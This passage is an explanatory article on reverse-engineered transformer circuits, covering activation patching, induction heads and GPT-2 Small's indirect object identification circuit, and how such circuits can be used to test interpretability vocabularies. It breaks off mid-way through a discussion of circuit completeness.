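# Reverse-engineered circuits in language models as test beds for interpretability abstractions

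## Transformers, circuits and what an abstraction claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs internally. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Nobody has done this for a whole language model of practical size. But for a few narrow tasks, such as continuing a repeated phrase or picking the right name to end a sentence, researchers have traced which parts of a network perform the task and, in varying detail, how. They call such an account a circuit. Circuits also interest people who design vocabularies for describing networks, because a new vocabulary needs to be tested on a case where much of the right description is already available.

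### One token's path through a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a score for every token that could come next. Almost all current language models are transformers. Suppose the text so far is "Nobel Peace" and the next token should be "Prize". The transformer computes its scores for the next token at the position of "Peace".

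The model looks up a vector for "Peace", its embedding. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much circuit work rests, also adds a vector that marks the token's place in the sequence. The result is the first value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps at each position. Each layer reads the total and adds to it, first through attention and then through a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, the layer computes

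h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the layer this way and leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. At the end, the stream equals the embedding plus everything that any part of the network wrote into it. Much of circuit analysis depends on that sum, since a researcher can ask what each term contributed.

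The attention step is a sum over attention heads, which run in parallel (the smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads in each). Heads are the only parts that move information between positions. At "Peace", a head computes a vector called a query, and at "Peace" and every earlier position it computes a key and a value. The better a position's key matches the query, the more weight the head gives that position's value. The head then adds up the weighted values and writes the result into the stream. Elhage and colleagues showed that this process separates into two parts, each governed by its own product of weight matrices. The query–key (QK) part determines where the head reads, and the output–value (OV) part determines what it writes from there. A head whose QK part favours the previous position will carry some information from "Nobel" to "Peace".

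The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (such as one that turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons, and a layer typically has four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions. One neuron might become active only when the stream holds both "Peace" and the trace of "Nobel". After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

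### Features, superposition and circuits

The individual numbers in the residual stream have no special meaning. Because every layer reads and writes the stream through matrices, rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for features, which they usually model as directions in the space. Barez and colleagues use a broader working definition, in which a feature is a geometric structure in the activations that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the field still lacks a satisfying formal account of what a feature is.

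Many neurons respond to several unrelated features of the input. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) did this when features were rare, though the features then interfered with one another. For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but three features can share it if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is fully on, it reads as 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along the other two, and a function that zeroes negative numbers removes the error. When two are fully on together, each reads as only 0.5, so the scheme works well as long as this seldom happens. In large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues point to work in which neurons took on several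 meanings even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Researchers treat a model's computation as a graph, with parts of the model as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. The analyst chooses what counts as a part. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used attention heads as nodes and noted that this is coarser than earlier work on vision models, where the nodes were features. A published circuit therefore reflects a choice of units, which causes trouble when researchers later use the circuit to judge between rival choices of unit.

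### Finding out what a part does

The simplest experiment is ablation, which replaces a part's output with something uninformative to see what stops working. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later parts of the network depend on the output's usual average as a kind of constant. Mean ablation uses the output's average over a set of inputs, which removes only the information that varies across the set. The choice of set therefore matters a good deal. If every sentence in it repeats a name, the average still carries the information that some name is repeated. Resample ablation uses the part's actual output from a run on another input.

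Resample ablation is one direction of activation patching. Activation patching means running the model on two inputs and copying chosen activations from one run into the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes the two directions. Noising copies activations from a corrupted run into a clean run and shows which parts the model needs for the behaviour. Denoising copies activations from a clean run into a corrupted run and shows which parts are enough to restore the behaviour.

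Their toy example is the "Nobel Peace" model, in which a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head supplies 1 if the previous word is "Nobel" and 0 otherwise, and the embedding supplies 1 if the current word is "Peace" and 0 otherwise. The neuron adds the two, subtracts 1 and sets any negative result to 0. The logit of "Prize" is six times the neuron's output, and the logit of a rival continuation, "talks", is always 2. The measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer, "Prize", minus the logit of the chosen wrong answer, "talks".

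| Run | Head | Embedding | Neuron | "Prize" logit | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: "Nobel Peace" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | +4 |
| Corrupted: "green table" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Denoising: corrupted run, head from clean | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Denoising: corrupted run, neuron from clean | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | +4 |
| Noising: clean run, head from corrupted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) defines the patching effect as the gap between the patched run and the corrupted run. The effect is 0 for the head and 6 for the neuron, which is the full gap between the clean and corrupted runs. An experimenter who only restored parts would conclude that the head does nothing, but the noising run in the last row shows that the model needs it. The head and the embedding work as an AND gate, so restoring one has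 no effect while the other is still corrupted. Noising has a similar problem with OR gates. If either of two heads is enough, breaking one changes nothing, so noising them one at a time misses both.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other measures. It is close to a linear function of the residual stream, so a part that adds 2 to the right answer's logit raises the difference by roughly 2 whatever the rest of the network is doing, whereas the same increase might raise that answer's probability by one percentage point or by forty. The difference also isn't affected by parts that raise both answers' logits equally. But a corrupted run often strongly favours the wrong answer, and then any patch that damages the model and flattens its predictions will raise the difference and look like a success.

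Researchers can use these tools to check whether a circuit is faithful, meaning that it reproduces what the network computes under a stated test. Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside their circuit and compared the average logit difference that remained, F(C), with that of the full model, F(M). The smaller the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, the more faithful the circuit. Other researchers also require that removing the circuit destroy the behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. Any such figure depends on the inputs, the replacement values and the measure. If a model runs two identical pathways but needs only one, a circuit that includes just one of them omits half the mechanism and is still entirely faithful.

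### Three descriptions of one head

An interpretability abstraction consists of a set of units for describing a network, a set of relations between those units, and a claim about which aspects of the computation the description preserves. The claim determines what would make the abstraction wrong, so it deserves at least as much attention as the units, which people tend to argue about.

An experimenter could describe the head that copies the previous word in the toy model in three ways, each making a different claim. The first description is "this head", a node with an edge to the neuron. It claims that the behaviour survives when the experimenter ablates everything outside the named parts, but it doesn't specify what the head carries. The second is a direction in the residual stream that means "the word before this was Nobel". It claims that adding or removing that direction changes the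 output just as changing the previous word would, and it would still be true if a different head wrote the direction. The third is a line of a program, `previous = token[i − 1]`. It makes the strongest claim, because it covers words nobody has tried and implies that if an experimenter swaps in the head's output from a text with "Ford" in that place, everything downstream will behave as if the previous word had been "Ford".

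*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested a head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, that an earlier study had labelled a previous-token head. On 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label may still describe the head's role in a circuit correctly, but "copy the previous token" would be wrong more often than right as a line of a program meant to hold for all text.

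Sharkey and colleagues doubt that heads, neurons or layers are natural units, since single heads and neurons have several functions and some representations seem to spread over several layers. This is an objection to those particular units, not to coarse description in general. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe causal abstraction, the theory that a simpler causal model can faithfully simplify a more detailed one. By that standard, a coarse description can omit any amount of detail as long as its predictions about interventions are correct.

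### Why known circuits, and the danger of circularity

For most behaviours of most models, nobody knows the true features or steps, so a method's output can't be checked against them. Judging it by plausibility is unreliable. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT in which people assigned very different meanings to the same directions depending on which dataset supplied the examples, and other work in which arbitrarily chosen directions yielded convincing explanations. It is also unsafe to assume that a network solves a problem as a person would. A small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face used a method based on Fourier transforms, which its investigators understood only in retrospect.

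Known circuits can suggest primitives for a vocabulary and test whether the vocabulary is adequate. If heads that copy from the previous position turn up in one circuit after another, that operation is a reasonable candidate for a primitive. If a vocabulary cannot express a computation researchers already understand, or describes it incorrectly, it has failed a specific test.

Using the same circuits to design an abstraction and to test it biases the test. Suppose a designer notices copying heads in the published circuits, builds a vocabulary with "copy" as a basic term, and then reports that the vocabulary describes those circuits well. That result was almost guaranteed. A less obvious bias comes from how the circuits were found. If the original researchers used heads as nodes and identified the important ones by patching, a new method that also ranks heads by patching will tend to agree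 with them, and a method with different units will look worse even where it is more accurate.

Haklay and colleagues built an AI agent to explain the parts of circuits from six published analyses and compared its explanations with the human ones. The agent seemed competitive. But the model behind it, Claude Opus 4.1, could list from memory the heads of at least one of these circuits and their roles, so the agent may have recalled some explanations instead of working them out. Some of the human explanations were also doubtful. People who design abstractions have read the same few papers, so they may also be relying on prior knowledge of the circuits.

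One partial remedy is to draw primitives from some circuits and test them on others, though few circuits are available. Another is to score a description against the model's behaviour instead of the human labels. Haklay and colleagues swapped the weights of one head for those of another and measured how much the output changed, reasoning that heads with the same role should be interchangeable. Across five tasks, the experts' groupings of heads scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on a standard measure of how well groups hold together, against −0.28 to −0.18 for random groupings. The labels therefore seem to reflect something real, though rather loosely in the weakest case. A third remedy is to build networks whose mechanism is known in advance. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) relies on partly synthetic circuits of this kind, which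 are smaller and more algorithmic than many mechanisms in naturally trained models. A vocabulary of program-like steps probably fits these circuits more easily than it would fit those mechanisms.

### Degrees of characterisation

Researchers say they have "characterised" a circuit when they have done very different things. The least demanding of these is locating its parts, which means identifying which heads matter for a task and which mostly do not. Automated search methods stop there. The next step is describing each head's role, such as "copies the previous token", usually based on where the head attends and the effect of ablating it. Haklay and colleagues' agent starts from a list of located parts and describes only their roles.

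A list of the parts' roles does not specify an algorithm. To test a proposed algorithm, an experimenter states which variable each part carries, replaces the part's activation with one from an input where that variable has a different value, and checks that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Some researchers want an algorithm tested this way for the entire route from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that by this standard, even the account of induction heads, the best-known result in the field, explains only one component of the pathway.

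Explaining the weights means using the learned numbers to show why the parts behave as they do on any input. Elhage and colleagues did this for one-layer attention-only models. They multiplied a head's OV matrices with the embedding and unembedding matrices to get a table of how much attending to each token raises or lowers the logit of each possible output token, without running the model.

Some parts of a circuit can be reverse-engineered more fully than others. Wang and colleagues used the weights to check that the heads that write the answer copy names. They did not have time to do the corresponding check on the heads that detect a repeated name, and they left the role of the MLPs to later work.

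## Induction, a two-head circuit for continuing repeated text

Induction means continuing a sequence that has already appeared in the text. If token B followed token A earlier and A appears again, a model that performs induction raises its score for B. A and B can be any tokens. For example, if the surname "Dursley" is split into several tokens and has appeared once, the model can complete it from the first token the next time.

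Elhage and colleagues found the circuit for continuing repeated text in a two-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLPs. In a one-layer model of the same kind, a head can attend to an earlier token and copy it, but it has no information about what came before that token, so it can only copy tokens that are generally plausible after the current one. In the two-layer model, a head in the first layer supplies the missing information to heads in the second.

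### Where a head reads and what it writes

Let x_i be the residual stream at position i. A head has four learned matrices: W_Q, W_K and W_V produce the query, key and value, and W_O converts the result back to the size of the stream. The matrices only ever act in pairs, so two formulas describe the head:

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

output(i) = Σ_j A(i, j) W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V

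A(i, j) is the attention weight that position i gives to position j, computed by taking a softmax of the scores over all positions up to i. W_QK is the head's query–key matrix, and W_OV is its output–value matrix. The formulas leave out layer normalisation and a constant scale. If a researcher records the attention weights and holds them fixed, the head's output becomes a linear function of the residual stream.

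This separation causes observable errors in the model's predictions. Suppose one head in a one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its reading part depends on "keep" and the current word, "in" or "at". Its writing part depends on "keep" and the predicted word, "mind" or "bay". Neither part depends on all three words, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in trained models, which is decent evidence that the split is more than a convenient way to write the equations.

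### How one head feeds another

A second-layer head reads a stream that already includes the first layer's outputs. A first-layer head h can therefore affect a second-layer head g in three ways. In query composition, what h wrote at the current position changes g's query. In key composition, what h wrote at an earlier position changes that position's key, and so how strongly g attends to it. In value composition, g moves what h wrote at the positions it attends to into the current position. This behaves like an extra head with attention pattern A^g A^h and output–value matrix W_OV^g W_OV^h. Query and key composition only change where g attends.

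The weights give a measure of how strongly two heads compose. For key composition it is

‖W_QK^g W_OV^h‖ / (‖W_QK^g‖ ‖W_OV^h‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ratio is large when g's keys depend on the directions that h writes to. For query composition the formula uses the transpose of W_QK^g, and for value composition it uses W_OV^g instead. Elhage and colleagues subtracted the value they would expect from random matrices of the same shape. One first-layer head stood out, with strong key composition into several second-layer heads. It attended mainly to the token just before the current one, which makes it a previous-token head. The second-layer heads were the induction heads.

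### A B C A in numbers

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the stream has six numbers at each position. The first three mark the token at that position, with A as (1, 0, 0), B as (0, 1, 0) and C as (0, 0, 1). The last three start at zero. The weights below are invented.

At every position, the previous-token head attends to the previous position, and its W_OV copies the first half of that position's stream into the second half of the current position's stream. At B, the stream changes from (0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0), which encodes that the current token is B and the previous token is A.

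The induction head's W_QK compares the first half of the stream at the current position with the second half at each position it could attend to, and multiplies the result by 4. The score is 4 wherever the preceding token equals the current token, and 0 everywhere else. From the final A, the scores and weights are:

| Position | Token | Preceding token, as written by the first head | Score | Attention weight |
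|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | B | A | 4 | 0.948 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.017 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.017 |

The attention weight on B is e⁴/(e⁴ + 3). The induction head's W_OV adds 5 times the attention weight on each position to the logit of the token there. B gains 4.74, A gains 0.17 from its two positions together, and C gains 0.09. If the rest of the model gives the three tokens equal logits, the probability of B rises from one third to 98%.

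Zero-ablating the previous-token head sets all four scores to 0, so each position gets a weight of 0.25. The induction head then adds 2.5 to A and 1.25 each to B and C. The probability of B falls to 18%, and A becomes the most likely token at 64%. The induction head's parameters haven't changed. The previous-token head contributed only through the induction head's keys and wrote nothing that raised B directly.

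In a trained model the comparison happens through a product of matrices. If t_i is the vector that marks which token stands at position i, and W_E is the embedding matrix, the relevant part of the score is

t_iᵀ W t_(j−1), where W = W_Eᵀ W_QK^ind W_OV^prev W_E

The superscripts refer to the induction head and the previous-token head. If W gives high values when its two tokens are the same, the induction head attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current token.

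### How far the small-model account goes

Elhage and colleagues checked this on the weights using eigenvalues. When a matrix only scales a vector, the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A positive eigenvalue in the matrix from input tokens to output logits means, roughly, that some group of tokens raises its own logits. Random matrices have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In the induction heads, both the matching matrix W and the copying matrix had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues. The researchers had selected these heads for their strong key composition, but they argued that this didn't make the check circular, because strong composition could just as well have come with negative eigenvalues. Positive eigenvalues are evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

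They also ran the heads on random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right positions, which they could not have done by relying on a stored table of common word pairs. Others have since tested the account by swapping internal states between inputs. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* did this in another two-layer attention-only model.

Even this account is incomplete. A software bug distorted the original measurements of composition. The corrected measurements still show the previous-token head's role, but they also show that two of the induction heads draw on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. These two induction heads probably match on more than one preceding token, which the simple formula above omits. Most heads in the model take no substantial part in composition and amount to a very large table of word associations. A researcher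 can look up entries in this table but could hardly hold it all in mind. According to the abstract of *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, relatively little is known about why models form several induction heads and how these depend on one another.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, report two further results, from slightly larger models, for which they had no explanation. In a six-layer attention-only model, removing one head that is not an induction head has much the same effect as undoing the stage of training in which induction heads form. In a six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head changes their measure of context use in the opposite direction from removing the others.

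### From copying to in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues asked whether induction heads explain in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more text. They measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Because weights are hard to analyse in models with MLPs, they defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random sequences. An induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token and raise the attended token's logit.

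Olsson and colleagues' causal evidence comes from small models. In attention-only models of up to six layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Removing them from small models with MLPs also reduced in-context learning, but they considered this only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism, since attention and MLPs may produce in-context learning jointly. They ran no ablations on their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters.

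For those models the evidence is mostly correlational. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared in a short window early in training, and in the same window the drop in loss grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. (A drop of 0.4 nats multiplies the probability of the right token by about 1.5, on a geometric average.) The coincidence is striking across 34 models, though the researchers had only about fifteen training snapshots for the large ones. They also raised a serious alternative explanation themselves. Models may first learn to compose layers in this window, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time.

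In an experiment that falls between ablation and correlation, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each head could blend the previous position's key into the current one, with a learned mixing weight. A single head could then match on the preceding token without a separate previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump in in-context learning, which they otherwise never do, and two-layer models showed it earlier. So matching on the preceding token is enough to produce the jump in small models, though large models could also rely on other mechanisms.

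The researchers also found heads in their largest model that copied random sequences and also helped translate between English, French and German or matched lines by category. They proposed that such heads perform a looser induction, in which something like A followed by something like B makes B likely after A. They offered these few selected examples as a reason to find the larger hypothesis plausible.

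### What later experiments changed

Crosbie and Shutova (2024) later removed a small share of the induction heads from two large models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B (*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*). Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, close to chance. On language tasks, the models lost most of the benefit of examples in the prompt.

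*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) gives a different reading of such results. It compares induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes the task demonstrated by a set of examples, such as "give the capital". Adding that output to a prompt without useful examples can make a model perform the task. Across 12 models, the top 2% of heads of each kind overlapped little or not at all, but function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating induction heads therefore tends to remove some function vector heads too. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function vector heads intact, ablating induction heads in models above a billion parameters reduced accuracy on few-shot tasks (tasks demonstrated by a handful of examples) about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function vector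 heads while keeping the top induction heads intact still reduced accuracy substantially.

This is compatible with the 2022 ablations, because Olsson and colleagues measured loss at different positions, while Yin and Steinhardt mainly measured few-shot accuracy. On the loss measure, induction heads still mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the margin shrank with size. Many function vector heads scored highly for induction early in training and then changed, which led Yin and Steinhardt to speculate that induction helps function vector heads develop.

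Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the developmental link by training a one-billion-parameter model with every token that induction could have predicted, 31.7% of the total, left out of the loss. The model was 66% less accurate than a normally trained one at repeating random sequences, and only one head instead of 12 passed a high threshold for attending to the right place. A control model with equally many randomly chosen tokens left out copied almost as well as the normal one. Yet on 34 few-shot tasks whose answers require more than copying, the altered model averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. When the researchers excluded examples that happened to contain the right answer, the altered model did better than the normal one, 22.1% against 15.1%.

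The experiment can't show that induction contributes nothing to few-shot learning, because some induction survived in the altered model, the main results come from one training run per condition, and the accuracies are low. But it is strong evidence against the idea that few-shot learning requires induction heads to form suddenly and on a large scale. Şahin and colleagues also recomputed the loss measure using only tokens that induction could not predict, and the sudden jump in the normal model disappeared. Much of the original coincidence in timing therefore seems to have occurred because both measurements captured copying.

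Training for more induction doesn't reliably help either. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed repeated random snippets into the training text, which increased induction-head activity but didn't consistently improve few-shot performance. Removing the strongest induction heads did the most relative harm in models trained on natural text alone, so a high induction score is a poor guide to how much a model depends on the head. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives a reason for caution about explaining behavior in terms of heads. Removing the single top induction head clearly reduced copying from context in three small open models but had weak or non-significant effects in the GPT-2 family, and removing the MLP in the same layer had as large an effect or larger.

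The idea of looser induction has held up better, but the heads that do it may not be the ones that copy tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters have largely separate heads for copying tokens and for copying whole words or concepts. With 32 token-copying heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it had been asked to repeat. Ablating the concept-copying heads impaired performance on translation and synonym tasks but left verbatim copying intact. The division was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

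### What the circuit suggests for an abstraction

The natural unit for describing induction is a relation between two heads. The label "copies the previous token" may describe the first head correctly, but it doesn't imply induction, which depends on a second head using the copied information in its keys. A graph with a plain arrow between the heads omits this dependence. The arrow has to specify whether the first head's output enters the second head's query, key or value, because each choice predicts a different result when an experimenter patches only that input. Two heads may also be too few to describe the circuit. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating a separate group of "context matching" heads made induction heads attend less accurately on sequences with hidden structure.

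The circuit is also evidence for describing a head by two parts, what it reads and what it writes, instead of by one label. Olsson and colleagues found heads in their larger models that attend exactly where an induction head would but lower the logit of the token they attend to. In the altered model of Şahin and colleagues, six of the ten heads with the best matching scores suppressed the right token, compared with two of ten in the normal model. Describing reading and writing separately lets us keep the reading rule for these heads and change "copy" to "suppress", where a vocabulary with one label per head would need a new name. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the description of reading by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features, so the terms being matched need not be tokens.

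Key composition is only one way to build an induction head. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another in GPT-2, which stores position in the residual stream. In this version, given the sequence A B C A, an earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies its position. The induction head shifts that position forward by one in its query and so attends to B. The one-line program "return the token that followed the last copy of this one" describes both versions equally well, but they differ under intervention. Ablating the earlier head at B should break the key-composition version, while breaking the GPT-2 version should require ablating that head at the second A.

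## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small also uses induction heads in a larger circuit, where they help rule out a name. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". Wang and colleagues called this task indirect object identification and found 26 attention heads that the model uses to perform it.

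Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random first names, and used each template in two versions, with the right name before or after the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit exceeded the repeated name's by 3.56 on average and was higher 99.3% of the time. The right name received only 49% of the probability, since other words can also follow "to". The logit difference leaves out those words, so the circuit explains how the model chooses between the two names but not why it produces a name at all. The ablations have the same limit because they replace a head's output with its average over sentences that have the same template but three unrelated names, and this average still carries the information that a name should come next.

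A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. The table lists the heads that Wang and colleagues believe carry out this procedure. A label such as 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | Works at | Attends mainly to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | which token came before |
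| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | the same |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | a signal to avoid "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | "Mary" with the sign reversed |
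| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies | mostly "Mary", once the name movers are gone |

### From the repeated name to the answer

Two groups of heads detect the repetition at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to "went", where a previous-token head has written "John". Later heads use the induction heads' output as information about the position of the first "John", whereas an induction head would normally raise the logit of "went". Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the output comes to carry that information.

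Outside the task, most of these heads still behave as their labels suggest. On repeated sequences of random tokens, 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after that copy. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have less clear attention patterns. They affect where the S-inhibition heads attend, and Wang and colleagues guess that these three heads amplify the signal from the heads with clearer patterns.

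The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") attend from the final word, "to", back to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51. They move the information that the earlier heads wrote at the second "John" to the final word, where it enters the name movers' queries and lowers their attention to the first "John".

The name movers attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and copy what they attend to. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at each name after the first MLP and multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix, to simulate the head attending only to that name. For the name movers, the name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. The name movers therefore rely on the S-inhibition heads to rule out "John" by steering their attention away from it.

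This route uses all three kinds of composition. Previous-token heads affect the induction heads' keys, the heads that detect repetition affect the S-inhibition heads' values, and the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers' queries.

The circuit consists of 26 attention heads and doesn't include the MLPs. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact in their main experiments and found that the model could still do the task after they removed any one MLP other than the first. But when they removed every MLP after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, which means the model favored the wrong name, "John". The task therefore depends on the later MLPs in a way that the circuit doesn't explain.

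### Tracing connections by path patching

Ablating an S-inhibition head lowers the logit difference, but the result doesn't reveal whether the head acts on the output directly, through the name movers or through something else. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these routes. It measures the effect of one head, the sender, on a chosen receiver, excluding routes through other heads. Suppose the sender is 8.10 and the receivers are the name movers' queries. The method takes four runs:

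1. Run the model on a corrupted sentence with three unrelated names, and store the output of 8.10.
2. Run it on the original sentence, and store the output of every head.
3. Run the original sentence again with 8.10's output from the corrupted run and all other heads frozen at their original outputs. Let the MLPs recompute, and store the queries that the name movers would now form.
4. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the name movers' queries to the stored values. Let everything after them recompute, and measure the logit difference.

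In ordinary activation patching, changing head 8.10 would also change every later head that reads from it. Here, the freeze in the third run blocks those indirect effects. The "direct" connection still passes through any MLPs in between, so an edge in this circuit may include computation that the circuit doesn't show.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. With the logits as receiver, corrupting head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, and corrupting 10.7 or 11.10 greatly increased it. With the name movers' queries as receiver, four heads had notable effects, and they named these the S-inhibition heads. Tracing the S-inhibition heads' values identified the two clearer duplicate-token heads and the two clearer induction heads, and tracing the induction heads' keys identified 2.2 and 4.11. The search was not exhaustive. They did not trace the name movers'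 keys, because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its keys probably hold little information about the task. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later generalized the technique into a formalism for claims about which paths matter.

### The name and its position

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from "John" with two kinds of information, which Wang and colleagues call the token signal and the position signal. The token signal would carry the name itself, so that the name movers avoid "John" wherever it appears. The position signal would carry a position, so that they avoid whichever of the two names comes second.

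To separate the two signals, the researchers ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from a sentence in which one or both signals differed. The names in the table are examples, and the logit difference is always the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

| Sentence supplying the outputs | Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference | 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token |
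|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | original (1) | original (1) | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Anna and Paul … Paul | unrelated (0) | original (1) | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John and Mary … Mary | inverted (−1) | original (1) | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John and Mary … John | original (1) | inverted (−1) | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Paul and Anna … Paul | unrelated (0) | inverted (−1) | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Mary and John … Mary | inverted (−1) | inverted (−1) | −3.16 | −3.30 |

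Inverting the position signal makes the model prefer "John", even when the token signal correctly identifies "John" as the repeated name. Inverting the token signal alone only weakens the preference for "Mary". The formula in the last column is Wang and colleagues' summary of the results. Its values are 0.14 to 0.45 below the measured ones in every row, so it probably needs a constant term. The two effects are roughly additive, though, and the position signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal.

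The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with an altered position produced at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not its position produced less than 8% of that drop. The token signal must therefore have another source, perhaps the second "John" itself, which the S-inhibition heads attend to.

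The meaning of "position" here is less certain. Adding words before the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 against 3.56), so the signal doesn't depend on an absolute place in the text. Wang and colleagues expected it to encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John". *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) suggests that it encodes whether the repeated name came before or after "and". Both readings fit the original templates, so a narrow set of sentences can leave a variable's meaning unclear even when its effect is large.

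### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit, including faithfulness, which they measured as the gap |F(M) − F(C)| between the average logit differences of the full model and the circuit. The full model's average logit difference was 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's score.

Faithfulness turned out to be too easy a criterion to meet. The researchers also built a naive circuit from half of the full circuit's heads (13), leaving out the backup heads, the negative heads and the three heads with blurry attention patterns. Its gap was only 0.1, so it scores better than the full circuit on faithfulness alone.

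Completeness requires the circuit and the model to remain alike when both suffer the same damage. For every set K of nodes in the circuit, the incompleteness score

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

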